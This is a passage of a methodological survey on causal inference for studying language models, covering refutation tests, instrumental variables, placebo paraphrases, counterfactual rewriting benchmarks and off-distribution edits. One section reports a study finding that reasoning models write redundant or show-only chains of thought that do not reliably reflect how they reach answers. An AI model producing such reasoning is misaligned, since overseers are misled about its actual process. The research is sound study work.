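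The random-masking control is more informative than any of the four refutation tests. Hiding any tokens makes prediction harder and may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to syntax. Comparing against random masking largely removes the effect common to all masking, so the remaining difference depends on which tokens the researchers hid.

On one of the three similarity measures, the estimated effects ranged from −0.03 for comparison operators to −0.17 for strings. The paper interprets these effects in two ways that are hard to reconcile. According to its summary of the experiment, masking random tokens affects the predictions more than masking syntactic ones, which would mean that syntactic tokens are easier to predict. But according to its discussion, syntactic tokens "are not better predicted" than random ones. The second interpretation fits the negative signs better, provided that syntactic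 masking counts as the treatment.

The test results are similarly confusing. The paper labels one column of reruns as the subset test, which should reproduce the original estimate, but most of the values are close to zero (−0.004 for strings, for example). The researchers count this in the estimates' favour, so the column seems to hold placebo results. If it does hold subset results, nearly every estimate failed the test. One entry is 5.91, which is impossible for an effect on a scale from 0 to 1 and may be a misprint.

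The same group evaluated fill-in models on about 50,000 Python snippets in a related study, summarized in *SnipGen* (2025), the paper describing its tool for collecting code. After adjusting for properties of the code, the group found no evidence that the syntactic features it examined influenced accuracy.

### CausalSE and the three prompts

Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models*, demonstrate CausalSE by asking whether the wording and content of a prompt affect how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, completes Python code. They took about 2,900 snippets from GitHub and wrote three prompt templates:

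- The control asks the model to complete a method and gives its first lines, cut off at a random point.
- The first alternative asks for a method that starts with a given signature (its name and inputs), and tells the model to leave out comments and descriptions.
- The second alternative gives the signature, the first lines and a plain-English description of what the method does, and asks for code only.

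They ran each prompt five times and averaged the results. The outcome was the normalized Levenshtein distance between the model's code and the real code, which counts the edits needed to turn one into the other, so lower is better.

The researchers believed that properties of a snippet, such as its length and complexity, influence both the prompt and the result. They first adjusted for these properties with three propensity-score methods, then used features of the prompt's length and vocabulary as instruments in an instrumental variable estimate. They ran the placebo and random common cause tests on all of these estimates.

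| | First alternative | Placebo | Random covariate | Second alternative | Placebo | Random covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.0042 | −0.0001 | 0.0090 | −0.0098 | −0.0001 | −0.0082 |
| Stratification | 0.0090 | 0.0001 | 0.0091 | −0.0083 | 0.0001 | −0.0083 |
| Weighting | 0.0090 | −0.0001 | 0.0090 | −0.0083 | −0.0001 | −0.0083 |
| Instrument | 0.14 | −0.0003 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.035 | 0.036 |

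For the first alternative, the estimated effect is 0.009 with weighting and 0.14 with the instrument, about 15 times as large. Both estimates pass both tests, with placebo effects near zero and no change when a random covariate is added. Both are meant to measure the same effect, so at least one must be badly wrong despite passing. An analyst who had run only the instrumental estimate would have seen it pass both tests and would not have known about the disagreement.

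### Which estimate is right

Readers can check the effect of switching prompts without a refutation test, because every snippet seems to have gone through every template. The researchers report about 8,770 data points, three for each of their 2,900 or so snippets. The average distance was 0.0481 with the control prompt and 0.0571 with the first alternative, so the effect of switching is 0.0090. If the effect were 0.14, the average with the first alternative would have been about 0.19.

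The same design rules out the confounding that CausalSE was meant to remove. Every snippet got all three templates, so its length or complexity could not affect which template it got. As expected, adjusting by stratification or weighting leaves the raw differences in means, 0.0090 and −0.0083, unchanged to four decimal places.

The researchers interpret their results differently, writing that larger prompts appear to improve the code, but that the causal analysis finds "no statistically significant treatment effect" and the snippets' properties account for the correlation. They present this as an example of how CausalSE can stop people from adopting useless practices. The claim of no significant effect fits only the matching estimates, which have p-values of 0.42 and 0.29. Stratification and weighting both give p-values of 0.001. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers judge these two methods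 more robust than matching and describe the second alternative's advantage as marginal but statistically significant.

The second alternative's advantage is modest in absolute terms, but it reduces the distance by 17%, and the first alternative increases it by 19%. Each difference is about seven times its standard error, even without allowing for the pairing. Cosine similarity, another measure of how closely the generated code resembles the original, gives the same ranking, with 0.58 for the second alternative, 0.53 for the control and 0.43 for the first alternative. The researchers call this measure unclear, but the differences are many times larger than the bootstrapped errors they report.

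CausalSE also mentions, as a general limitation of software studies, that one cannot observe the same object under different treatments in a single experiment. This is true of programmers, but the paper's own experiment did observe the same 2,900 snippets under different treatments.

It is unclear what the 0.009 difference measures. According to the paper, the first alternative contains only the signature, so its prompts should contain less code than the control's. Yet they are 14 words longer than the control's on average, at the minimum and at the maximum, with exactly the same standard deviation of 42.69 words. This would be very unlikely unless both templates contained the same code. If they did, the difference comes from the instructions around the code rather than from the removal of any code.

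### Why prompt length fails as an instrument

An instrument should influence the treatment. Here the treatment influences the instrument, because the template determines how many words are added to the prompt. The rest of the prompt's length comes from the snippet, which is bound to affect how close the model gets to the real code.

A teaching handout on instrumental variables, *wald iv worksheet*, shows the step at which this matters. Write the outcome as Y = β₀ + β₁ · T + u, where u stands for everything else that affects it. Then for an instrument W,

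Cov(Y, W) = β₁ · Cov(T, W) + Cov(u, W)

If W has no connection with the outcome except through the treatment, the last term is zero, and dividing by Cov(T, W) gives the effect, β₁. If the last term is not zero, the result differs from β₁ by Cov(u, W) / Cov(T, W).

With the paper's figures one can see how large this error might be. Suppose the number of words in the prompt is the only instrument. For the control and the first alternative it is W = L + 14 · T, where L is the length of the control prompt for the same snippet. Let the distance rise by λ for each additional word of L. Half of the prompts have T = 1, so T has a variance of 0.25, and

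Cov(Y, W) / Cov(T, W) = β₁ + λ · 42.69² / (14 · 0.25) ≈ β₁ + 521 · λ

Snippets vary much more in length than the templates do, so even a slight influence of snippet length is multiplied by 521 in the instrumental estimate. If 100 more words raised the distance by 0.025, the estimate would be 0.14 when the true effect is 0.009. An increase of 0.025 is believable, since it implies a correlation of about 0.23 between snippet length and distance.

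The group had already found evidence of such a link. In *Benchmarking Causal Study to Interpret Large Language Models for Source Code*, Rodriguez-Cardenas, Palacio and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of prompting ChatGPT to complete Python methods, and found correlations of 0.40 to 0.45 between prompt size and the unnormalized distance. They treated prompt size as a confounder, which affects the outcome directly, but CausalSE treats much the same quantity as an instrument, which must not affect the outcome directly. The template sets part of the prompt's size, so that part belongs to the treatment and is neither a confounder nor an instrument.

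The instrumental estimate for the first alternative passed the random common cause test, but it was almost certain to pass. In an early version of PyWhy's source code, the instrumental estimator uses only the treatment, the outcome and the instruments, so adding a random covariate doesn't change the estimate.

The placebo result is almost as uninformative. Shuffling only the treatment would leave Cov(Y, W) unchanged and reduce the denominator to noise, so the ratio would vary widely. An average of −0.0003, so close to zero, suggests that the software shuffled the instrument too. That would have broken the link between prompt length and the outcome, and that link was the source of the error.

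For the second alternative, the instrumental estimate does fail. Its placebo effect is 0.035, and adding a random covariate lowers the estimate from 0.14 to 0.036. But if the covariate isn't used in the calculation, it cannot have caused the drop. The 0.14 may be a mistake, perhaps copied from the first alternative, in which case the tests were useful for exposing a reporting error. The researchers nevertheless write that the instrumental models "have the expected result on refuters", and conclude that the causal graph needs more hidden variables.

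### The fault in the matching

The random common cause test found the same real problem each time in these studies. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's code was on average 40% similar to the real code with the control prompt, 35% with one alternative prompt and 43% with the other. The matching estimates from that study and from CausalSE appear below, next to the estimates from the other two propensity-score methods.

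| | Matching | Matching with a random covariate | Stratification and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first alternative | −3.7 points | −5.2 points | −5.1 points |
| ChatGPT, second alternative | 6.9 points | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| GPT-3, first alternative | 0.0042 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| GPT-3, second alternative | −0.0098 | −0.0082 | −0.0083 |

In every row, adding a meaningless column moves the matching estimate to within 0.1 points or 0.0001 of the other methods' estimate. The likely cause is ties in the matching. If the same snippets appear in both groups, their properties don't predict which prompt they received, so every snippet has a propensity score of about one half. All untreated cases are then equally good matches for any treated case, and the software chooses among them arbitrarily. A random column breaks the ties differently on each rerun, and averaging over the reruns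 gives something close to the simple difference in means.

The placebo test also revealed the problem in the ChatGPT data. With matching, a placebo prompt had an estimated effect of 298 percentage points on a 100-point scale. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues noted that the matching results were unstable and based their conclusions on effects of −5.1 and 3.3 points, which are almost equal to the raw differences.

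These numbers don't support their claim that the second alternative performed better "purely" because of the information in the prompt. That alternative also used two prompts instead of one and asked the model to remove comments and optimize the code, and neither the placebo nor the random covariate removes any of these differences between the prompts.

### Editing one step of a model's reasoning

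Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by editing the text and running the model again. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) applies the average treatment effect to chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. The treatment is a single step, and the study estimates how much that step contributes to the answer.

Here the choice of what to hold fixed replaces the choice of confounders. The study defines the effect separately for two contexts, c:

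ATE(c) = P(Y = 1 | C = c, do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | C = c, do(X = 0))

X is the intervention on the step and Y is the outcome. When C = 1, the earlier steps stay as the model wrote them. When C = 0, the researchers alter all of them slightly, for example by changing numbers a little, which weakens their connection with the step in question.

The two effects can differ considerably. Suppose a model computes a total in its second step and repeats it in its fifth. Corrupting the fifth step may change nothing while the second still contains the right total, so the ATE in the intact context is about zero. When the second step is also corrupted, the model may depend on the fifth, and the ATE is large. An analyst who measured only the first effect would conclude that the model does not use the fifth step.

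The study scored the steps that eight leading models of 2025 wrote while solving mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. It concludes that such models can produce a good deal of reasoning that is redundant or only for show, so what they write is not a fully reliable account of how they reach their answers.

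## Whether the edit changed only the feature named

A researcher who edits an input and reruns the model avoids confounding, but the edit may change more than the feature it is named after. Suppose a patient's message begins "28F", and a researcher changes this to "28M" to test whether a model's medical advice depends on gender. In a longer message, the researcher would also have to replace pronouns, gendered nouns and perhaps a name. If the advice changes, gender may be the reason, but some models change their advice after almost any change in wording.

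### One treatment, several versions

Calling the result "the effect of gender" requires consistency, the assumption that every way of carrying out the treatment gives the same outcome (Y_i = Y_i(t) whenever T_i = t). Without it, according to *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, an analyst is "comparing different treatments under the same label". Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, add that the outcome must be the same whether the treatment arises naturally or through an intervention. For example, a letter a customer wrote politely must get the same score as one an experimenter made polite.

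VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of an operation that several surgeons perform. They write Y_i(a, k) for patient i's outcome if treatment a comes in version k, so Y_i(1, 2) is the outcome after surgery by the second surgeon. If the version makes no difference, which they call treatment variation irrelevance, then

Y_i(a, k) = Y_i(a, k′) for all versions k and k′

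If some surgeons are better than others, this is false, but surgery still has an average effect:

overall effect = E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))]

K(1) is the version a patient would get if treated, and K(0) is the version they would get if not. Patients who must decide whether to have an operation but can't choose the surgeon need the average effect over these versions. That average depends on who operates, so it would fall if the best surgeon retired.

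An edit to a text can also have different versions. The model that scores letters of complaint gives long letters 0.7 and short ones 0.2, and ignores politeness. One experimenter adds "please" to 100 letters, half of them short. No short letter becomes long, so the effect is zero. Another has a language model rewrite the same letters in a polite tone, which makes 10 of the 50 short letters long and raises the mean score by 0.05. If the two pool their results, their estimate of the effect of politeness is 0.025, and it would differ if one of them had edited more letters than the other.

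*Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) gives "prevention of obesity" as an example of a treatment with many possible implementations, and warns about using its estimated effect in one population to make decisions in another. The same warning applies to the 0.05 estimate, because customers who are polite in their own words may not lengthen their letters the way the language model did.

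Causal theorists disagree about whether having several versions of a treatment violates an assumption. Pearl, in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, argues that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and holds even if different versions have side effects. On this view, a researcher would add the side effects to the graph, with one path from the edit to the output through the gender the model reads and another through the wording. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, says sociologists have ignored this disagreement. The disagreement makes little practical difference here, because on either view a researcher who has measured the total effect of two paths can't credit all of it to one of them.

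### A paraphrase as a placebo

Zihao Yang, Mosh Levy, Yoav Goldberg and Byron Wallace bring this problem to language models in *Compared to What?*. Swapping "male" for "female" is a perfectly definite change of tokens, they argue, but it also alters the vocabulary, the grammar and the token statistics that the model picks up. They take three possible remedies from the work on versions of treatment. A researcher can specify the treatment so narrowly that its versions no longer matter, try many versions and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average over versions. They choose a form of the third and compare the edit with a placebo edit, a paraphrase that should leave the answer alone:

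1. Make the edit of interest and calculate the share of tokens it changes.
2. Have another language model (GPT-5.2) reword the original without changing its meaning, and keep asking until the share of changed tokens is within half a percentage point of the target. After 50 failed attempts, take the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.
3. Run the model under study on the original, the edited version and the paraphrase.
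4. Test whether the edit moved the output further than the paraphrase did.

In one case, a 28-year-old patient asks about arms that ache after sneezing. The gender swap changes one of the message's 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense" in the description of the ache.

Matching the size of the paraphrase to the size of the edit matters because larger rewordings have larger effects. When paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens in a set of medical cases, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens, the model changed 14% of its answers. Comparing a one-word edit with a thorough paraphrase would therefore make the edit's effect look negligible.

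Yang and colleagues measure the movement in several ways. The simplest is the flip rate, the share of answers that change. Two others, mutual information and the phi coefficient, measure how closely the answers before and after the edit agree. All three use only the final answers, so they miss a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. The remaining two measures compare the probabilities themselves. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after the edit, and M is the average of P and Q, then

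KL(P‖Q) = Σ_k P(k) · log[P(k) / Q(k)]

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M)

Both are zero if the edit changes nothing. With d standing for either measure, p_i for the original prompt, p_i′ for the edited one and p_i″ for the paraphrase, the test uses the differences

Δ_i = d(p_i, p_i′) − d(p_i, p_i″)

Yang and colleagues use a one-sided paired t-test of the null hypothesis that the mean of Δ_i is zero or less. For the measures based on final answers, they resample the prompts 1,000 times and count how often the edit has no larger an effect than the paraphrase.

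### Which effects stood out

The first experiment used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, leaving out questions for which gender is clinically relevant. It tested two smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

| | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
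| Model with 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The paper's abstract gives only the first row. The larger model changed fewer answers overall, but its answers changed more often after the gender swap than after the paraphrase, by 1.4 percentage points. That difference is about a fifth of the 7.4% that a researcher without a placebo would have reported.

Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient cases whose creators had concluded that changes of gender and style influence language models more than they influence human experts. For each case, a model answers whether the patient can manage at home, needs a visit, and needs tests or a specialist. The edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add uncertain phrases such as "I think", or add colourful language such as exclamations. Five of 120 tests on two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 were significant, all for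 colourful language and the smaller model. That edit changed the answer about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than its paraphrase did.

The 120 tests amount to 24 comparisons, because five measures describe the same answers, and the edit could be distinguished from the placebo in two of them. Each comparison had only 100 cases and needed a p-value below about 0.004 to allow for multiple testing, so a moderate effect could easily have been missed. The result for gender is somewhat stronger, because the gender edits also could not be distinguished from a second, weaker placebo, which added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the start of the prompt.

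The researchers also compared each edit's effect with the model's random variation by running every prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7. In 14 of the 24 comparisons, the edit changed the answers more than chance would explain, including two for the gender swap on the larger model. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect was not distinguishable from the paraphrase's. A researcher who had only rerun the unedited prompt would therefore have reported many more effects. Yang and colleagues point out that the two tests use different statistics, so the choice of comparison may not explain the whole difference.

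Their third reanalysis uses DiscrimEval, a benchmark by Alex Tamkin and colleagues with 70 yes-or-no decisions about people. The reanalysis compares a baseline description, a 60-year-old white man, with 14 others. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average. (A rise of 1 in log-odds takes a probability from 50% to 73%.) None of the 14 descriptions had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase of the same size. The smallest p-value was 0.007, above the threshold of 0.0036. Yang and colleagues note that Tamkin's team had studied a different model, Claude 2.0, so the new analysis doesn't contradict the old one.

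The researchers used two controls to check that the procedure can tell a strong effect from a trivial one. In the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed 87% of its answers and the larger one 96%, far more than after a paraphrase. In the negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older, for example 29 instead of 28. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no effect, and the fifth was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046).

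The positive control is an easy one, though. VanderWeele and Hernan observe that the version of a treatment may matter for one outcome but not another. Any wording that identifies the patient as a woman settles whether the patient is male, but the choice of wording could affect advice about a visit. Yang and colleagues' simulations are a better guide to moderate effects. The two measures based on probabilities detected most of them, while the three based on final answers hardly ever did.

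### Size and direction

The simulated effects were random, as likely to raise the probability of "yes" as to lower it. Discrimination usually has a direction, which the main test does not account for. Suppose that a model gives "yes" a probability of 50% in all 70 scenarios, and that describing the person as Black always raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1.0, which takes the probability to 73%. Suppose also that the paraphrases raise the log-odds by 1.5 in half of the scenarios and lower them by 1.5 in the other half, which takes the probability to 82% or 18%. The paraphrases move the output further, so the test does not distinguish the effect of race from that of paraphrasing, even though the model favours Black people in every scenario and the paraphrases have no effect on average.

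Something like this may have happened with DiscrimEval. The published results give the average direction of each demographic effect but not of the paraphrases' effects. Yang and colleagues explain that they used tests that ignore direction because each description is compared with a single reference profile, which doesn't fit their regression method well. But they had recorded the log-odds for the reference, the new description and the paraphrase in every scenario, so a paired test of the new description against the paraphrase would have taken direction into account.

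Comparing sizes can also miss an effect that has no consistent direction. If gender and wording affect the log-odds independently, their effects sometimes partly cancel. With a gender effect half as large as the wording effect, the typical movement is only about 12% larger than with wording alone (√(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12), and a study of 100 cases will often fail to detect that increase.

Yang and colleagues do provide a directional method, and it found an effect where the flip rate showed almost none. They took short biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gender, and had two models from the Qwen3 family choose the profession. Let d_i be 1 if the swap made biography i female and −1 if it made it male, and let Δ_i be the log-odds of "professor" after the swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase. The regression is

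Δ_i = β · d_i + ε_i

Half of the swaps went each way, so the estimate works out as

β̂ = ½ · (mean Δ for swaps to female − mean Δ for swaps to male)

If swapping gender in either direction makes a biography slightly awkward, and awkwardness lowers the log-odds, both means fall by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. The estimate was −0.52 for the smaller model and −0.49 for the larger one. A change of −0.5 would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38% on a biography that left the model undecided, but few did, because the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20. The flip rate, which is the share of answers that changed, was therefore less than one percentage point higher after the swap than after the paraphrase. In a second set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's flip rate was not significantly higher after the swap (p = 0.09), although the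 regression clearly showed an effect.

The result of a directional test also depends on the placebo. GPT-2 Large had seemed biased against Asian men in Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about pain treatment. Yang and colleagues changed white patients to Asian ones and compared the log-odds of treatment with those from two placebo edits of the white patient's case. The log-odds were 0.087 lower than with an irrelevant sentence added, a highly significant difference, but only 0.004 lower than with a matched paraphrase, which could easily be chance.

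Paraphrases can themselves change the meaning. A doctor might well take a "fairly intense" ache more seriously than a "somewhat intense" one, and if the model does too, the placebo has a real medical effect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it makes their tests conservative, because an edit then needs a larger effect to be detected. They advise reading their null results as a failure to distinguish the edit from the paraphrase, not as proof that the edit has no effect. This reply supports the few effects they found, but not their abstract's claim that the effects reported for MedPerturb "largely dissipate". To show that a gender swap does no more than a paraphrase, they would need an equivalence test like Hartman and Hidalgo's, with a stated limit on how much larger the swap's effect could be and still be harmless.

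The paraphrases also matched large edits poorly. When an edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within half a point of the target, and the rest changed too little. These weaker placebos make the null results for uncertain language more convincing and the positive result for colourful language slightly less convincing. For the two gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases matched.

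### What a shuffled label cannot reveal

A shuffled treatment and a paraphrase are both placebos, but only shuffling removes the effect of the whole edit, whether that effect came from the change in gender, wording or length.

A placebo edit produces a new text and a new output. It leaves out the feature of interest and keeps some of the changes that came with it. If the effects add up, we can write F for the effect of the feature, A for the effect of the accompanying changes and A′ for the effect of the placebo edit:

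effect of the edit = F + A

effect of the edit − effect of the placebo edit = F + A − A′

The difference equals F only if A′ = A, so the placebo has to include the accompanying change that matters. For the letters that a language model rewrote politely, F is 0 and A is 0.05, all of it due to length. Four checks give these results:

| Check | Estimated effect | Does politeness still seem to matter? |
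|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels "polite" and "original" | 0.00 | yes |
| Add a random covariate | 0.05 | yes |
| Paraphrase the letter without lengthening it | 0.00 | yes |
| Add as many neutral words as the polite version has | 0.05 | no |

The paraphrase fails to expose the error even if it changes as many tokens as the polite rewrite, because it can replace words where the polite rewrite adds them. The experimenter therefore has to guess which other changes might matter. An experimenter who suspects length can make the paraphrase as long as the polite rewrite, but may not think to match formality or spelling.

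### Rewriting the rewrite

Reber and colleagues designed RATE to cancel the unintended changes that accompany an edit, without anyone having to list them. They use a language model to rewrite each response that a reward model scores, to add or remove an attribute. The language model also makes unrequested changes. GPT-4o, for instance, corrects typos even when instructed to change nothing else, so comparing the original with its rewrite includes the effect of those corrections.

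Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the attribute, and compare the two rewritten versions. Write R for the reward and Re(y, w) for response y rewritten so that the attribute has the value w. For a response that originally had the attribute, the estimated effect is

δ_i = R(Re(Re(y_i, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y_i, 0))

and for one that didn't, it is

δ_i = R(Re(y_i, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y_i, 1), 0))

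The estimated ATE is the mean of δ_i over all the responses.

One of the paper's examples is a film review full of typing errors that begins "It wsa great to see". The attribute is whether the review starts with a vowel, which ought not to matter. The reward model scores the original −7.6. The first rewrite starts with "Great" and also fixes the typing errors, and it scores −5.6. The second rewrite starts with "It" again, without the errors, and also scores −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero.

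To see when this works in general, let g be the part of the reward that depends on the attribute and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic. Let h be the part that depends on whatever the rewriter may alter, such as spelling, which is ξ in the original, ξ′ after one rewrite and ξ″ after two. For a response that had the attribute,

original − rewrite = g(1) − g(0) + h(ξ) − h(ξ′)

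second rewrite − rewrite = g(1) − g(0) + h(ξ″) − h(ξ′)

The effect of interest is g(1) − g(0). The unwanted terms in the second line cancel on average if the rewriter's side effects have the same distribution whether it adds or removes the attribute. The derivation also assumes that the two parts of the reward add without interacting. Reber and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased under these two assumptions, and say the proof shows only that there are conditions under which the method works.

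In one test of the double rewrite, typing errors were added only to reviews that start with a vowel. As the errors increased, the estimated effect of starting with a vowel became more negative under both the simple comparison of unedited reviews and the single rewrite, but stayed near zero under the double rewrite. In a test of length on a classifier of film reviews, the single rewrite's estimate also started close to zero but drifted downwards as long reviews became more likely to be positive. The double rewrite's estimate did not drift.

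The correction can change the conclusions about a real model. The company NCSOFT built a reward model to reduce several biases in an earlier one, including a preference for long answers. According to RATE, this preference fell less than a simple comparison suggested, and the new model may have started to penalize complexity.

RATE doesn't help if the side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite. A rewriter that adds words to make a letter polite may well remove them to make it impolite. The two versions would then differ in length as well as tone, and RATE would again attribute about 0.05 to politeness. If the two parts of the reward interact, for example because a reward model penalizes spelling mistakes in cheerful reviews but not in angry ones, RATE measures the attribute's effect on tidied-up text, which could differ from its effect on the originals.

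Some texts don't have the attribute in either form. A sample response about seafood soup calls bouillabaisse a great example, yet it was labeled "negative". The first rewrite called it a wonderful example, and the reward barely rose, from 0.100 to 0.102. The second rewrite, meant to restore the supposed negativity, called it "disappointing", and the reward fell to 0.051. The estimated effect of positive sentiment is 0.002 from the single rewrite and 0.052 from the double one, but the larger number measures a contrast that was never in the original. Reber and colleagues found similar oddities in neutral questions, and check for them by reading samples. They concede that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite.

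### Edits written by people

In 2022, when Abraham and colleagues published CEBaB, machine rewriting was much less reliable than it is now, so they paid people to edit the restaurant reviews. Five other crowdworkers then labelled each text for food, service, ambiance and noise. Users of the dataset can therefore check whether an edit to the description of the food also changed what the review conveys about the service. The labels don't cover tone, length or vocabulary, which the editors may also have changed.

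Abraham and colleagues used the edited pairs to evaluate methods that explain a model's output by estimating the effect of each concept. Most did no better than a simple baseline that replaces the edited review with another customer's review that has the required combination of labels. Two years later, *MCCE* (2024) still described CEBaB as the only known dataset with approximate counterfactual texts that people had verified.

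Toker and colleagues, whose LIBERTy benchmark appeared in 2026, object that a human edit only approximates the text that would have existed if the concept had been different. They also consider CEBaB's reviews too short and its four concepts too simply related. LIBERTy's documents are interviews with nurses, medical forum posts and personal statements from job applicants. They average 310 to 350 words, with at least eight concepts each. GPT-4o writes every document from a list of concept values, a template taken from real texts or interview questions, and a few details about the author. The template and details stay the same in the edited version.

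On CEBaB, explanations based on edits by a language model beat those based on matching with similar existing texts, but the ranking reversed on LIBERTy. There, the average error was 0.55 for the language model's edits and 0.34 for the best matching method, where 0 is perfect. The edits ranked the effects of two changes correctly only 49% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 74% for the best matching method. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit short texts much as people do. If so, the earlier success showed that the models' edits resemble people's, and both could have been making the same unwanted changes. LIBERTy's task is also harder because a model that edits a candidate's education has to guess how the candidate's work experience would have changed, which the benchmark calculates from its own equations.

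LIBERTy's references are exact only for the process that generated them, which includes GPT-4o. When one concept changes, GPT-4o may phrase the rest of the document differently, and that becomes part of the measured effect. This complicates the benchmark's finding that models such as GPT-4o react little to race, gender and age, which Toker and colleagues attribute to training meant to reduce bias. Their sensitivity score adds up the sizes of the changes in the model's probabilities, regardless of direction. GPT-4o scored 0.21 for gender in the job applications, and some or all of that could be a reaction to the new wording. A placebo edit, such as having GPT-4o write the same application again with one of the candidate's hobbies changed, would help separate the reaction to wording from the reaction to gender.

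## Edited inputs unlike any the model normally receives

An edit that changes only the intended feature can still mislead, because it may produce an input that the model never receives in use. Suppose a researcher changes "28F" to "28M" in a patient's message but overlooks a later sentence about the patient's second pregnancy. Patients don't normally send such messages, so the model's answer to this one may be a poor guide to how gender affects its answers to real patients.

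### Features that always occur together

Overlap requires that treated and untreated cases both occur for every combination of the other variables. With T for the treatment and Z for the other variables,

0 < P(T = 1 | Z = z) < 1 for every z that occurs

The requirement fails when one feature determines another. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. If an analyst shuffles the pregnancy column to measure its importance, the model will run on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

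Janzing and colleagues' example of two binary features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in natural data can be extended to show the consequences. Three models, the first of which is theirs, give the following outputs:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Model x₁ | Model x₂ | Model x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), natural | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), natural | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), edited | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 1), edited | 0 | 1 | −5 |

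The models give the same output on every natural input, but changing x₁ from 0 to 1 with x₂ held at 0 changes their outputs by 1, 0 and 6. These changes are the same with x₂ held at 1, so they are also the average treatment effects of x₁.

An analyst cannot find these effects from natural data alone. The adjustment formula requires the mean output for cases with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and there are none. Regression cannot find them either, because any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Some software reports ½ and ½, but 1 and 0 or 6 and −5 would fit equally well.

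An experimenter can create the missing cases by running each model on 100 natural inputs with x₁ set to 0 and then to 1. Overlap then holds in the experiment, although it still fails in the model's normal use. The estimates are 1, 0 and 6, and all three pass the usual refutation tests. When the experimenter shuffles the labels for x₁, the placebo effects average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.55 for the third model. A regression on x₁ and x₂ reproduces each model exactly, so adding a random covariate leaves the estimates unchanged.

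The analyst's estimate of a half, which is wrong for all three models, also passes both tests. When a shuffled column replaces x₁, x₂ alone predicts the output perfectly, so the placebo effect is zero. Adding a random covariate leaves the estimate at a half. Neither test uses information about which combinations of features occur naturally.

### Whether strange inputs count

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a model's response to such inputs. Janzing and colleagues hold that a model is defined on every input it accepts, so its response to any edit is a true causal fact about it. *Null importance* (2026) turns this view into a definition, under which a feature is causally relevant if setting it to two different values can give different distributions of the outcome. By this definition, x₁ is causally relevant in the first and third models but not in the second.

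Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that when a researcher replaces features and a trained model's confidence drops, "there is no ambiguity" about the cause. A model trained on such edited inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

The opposing view is that people who ask what drives a model's output want to know about normal use, and a response to a strange input may not show how the model behaves then. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels "dog". If a researcher blacks out parts of a dog picture to find out which ones matter, the result will partly reflect this tendency. *Manifold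 Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) likewise objects that common ways of calculating Shapley values run the model on inputs it was not trained to handle.

Hase and colleagues agree with the critics because a model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends on factors the explanation isn't meant to measure, such as the model's random starting weights. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with BERT's mask token, the symbol for a blank. Every comparison uses the model's output for a lone mask. The sentiment data contained no masks, so that output reflects the model's starting weights more than anything it learned about sentiment. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

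Strange inputs can show which features a model uses, as the first side argues. Only they can distinguish a model that outputs x₁ from one that outputs x₂, and that distinction will matter if the two features ever differ, for example because a sensor breaks or an attacker changes one of them. But the second side is right about the size of the effect. The third model's outputs never differ by more than 1 in normal use, so an effect of 6 cannot describe what x₁ does there. A researcher who finds an effect of 6 can say that x₁ affects the output when x₂ is held fixed, but not that x₁ accounts for the variation users see.

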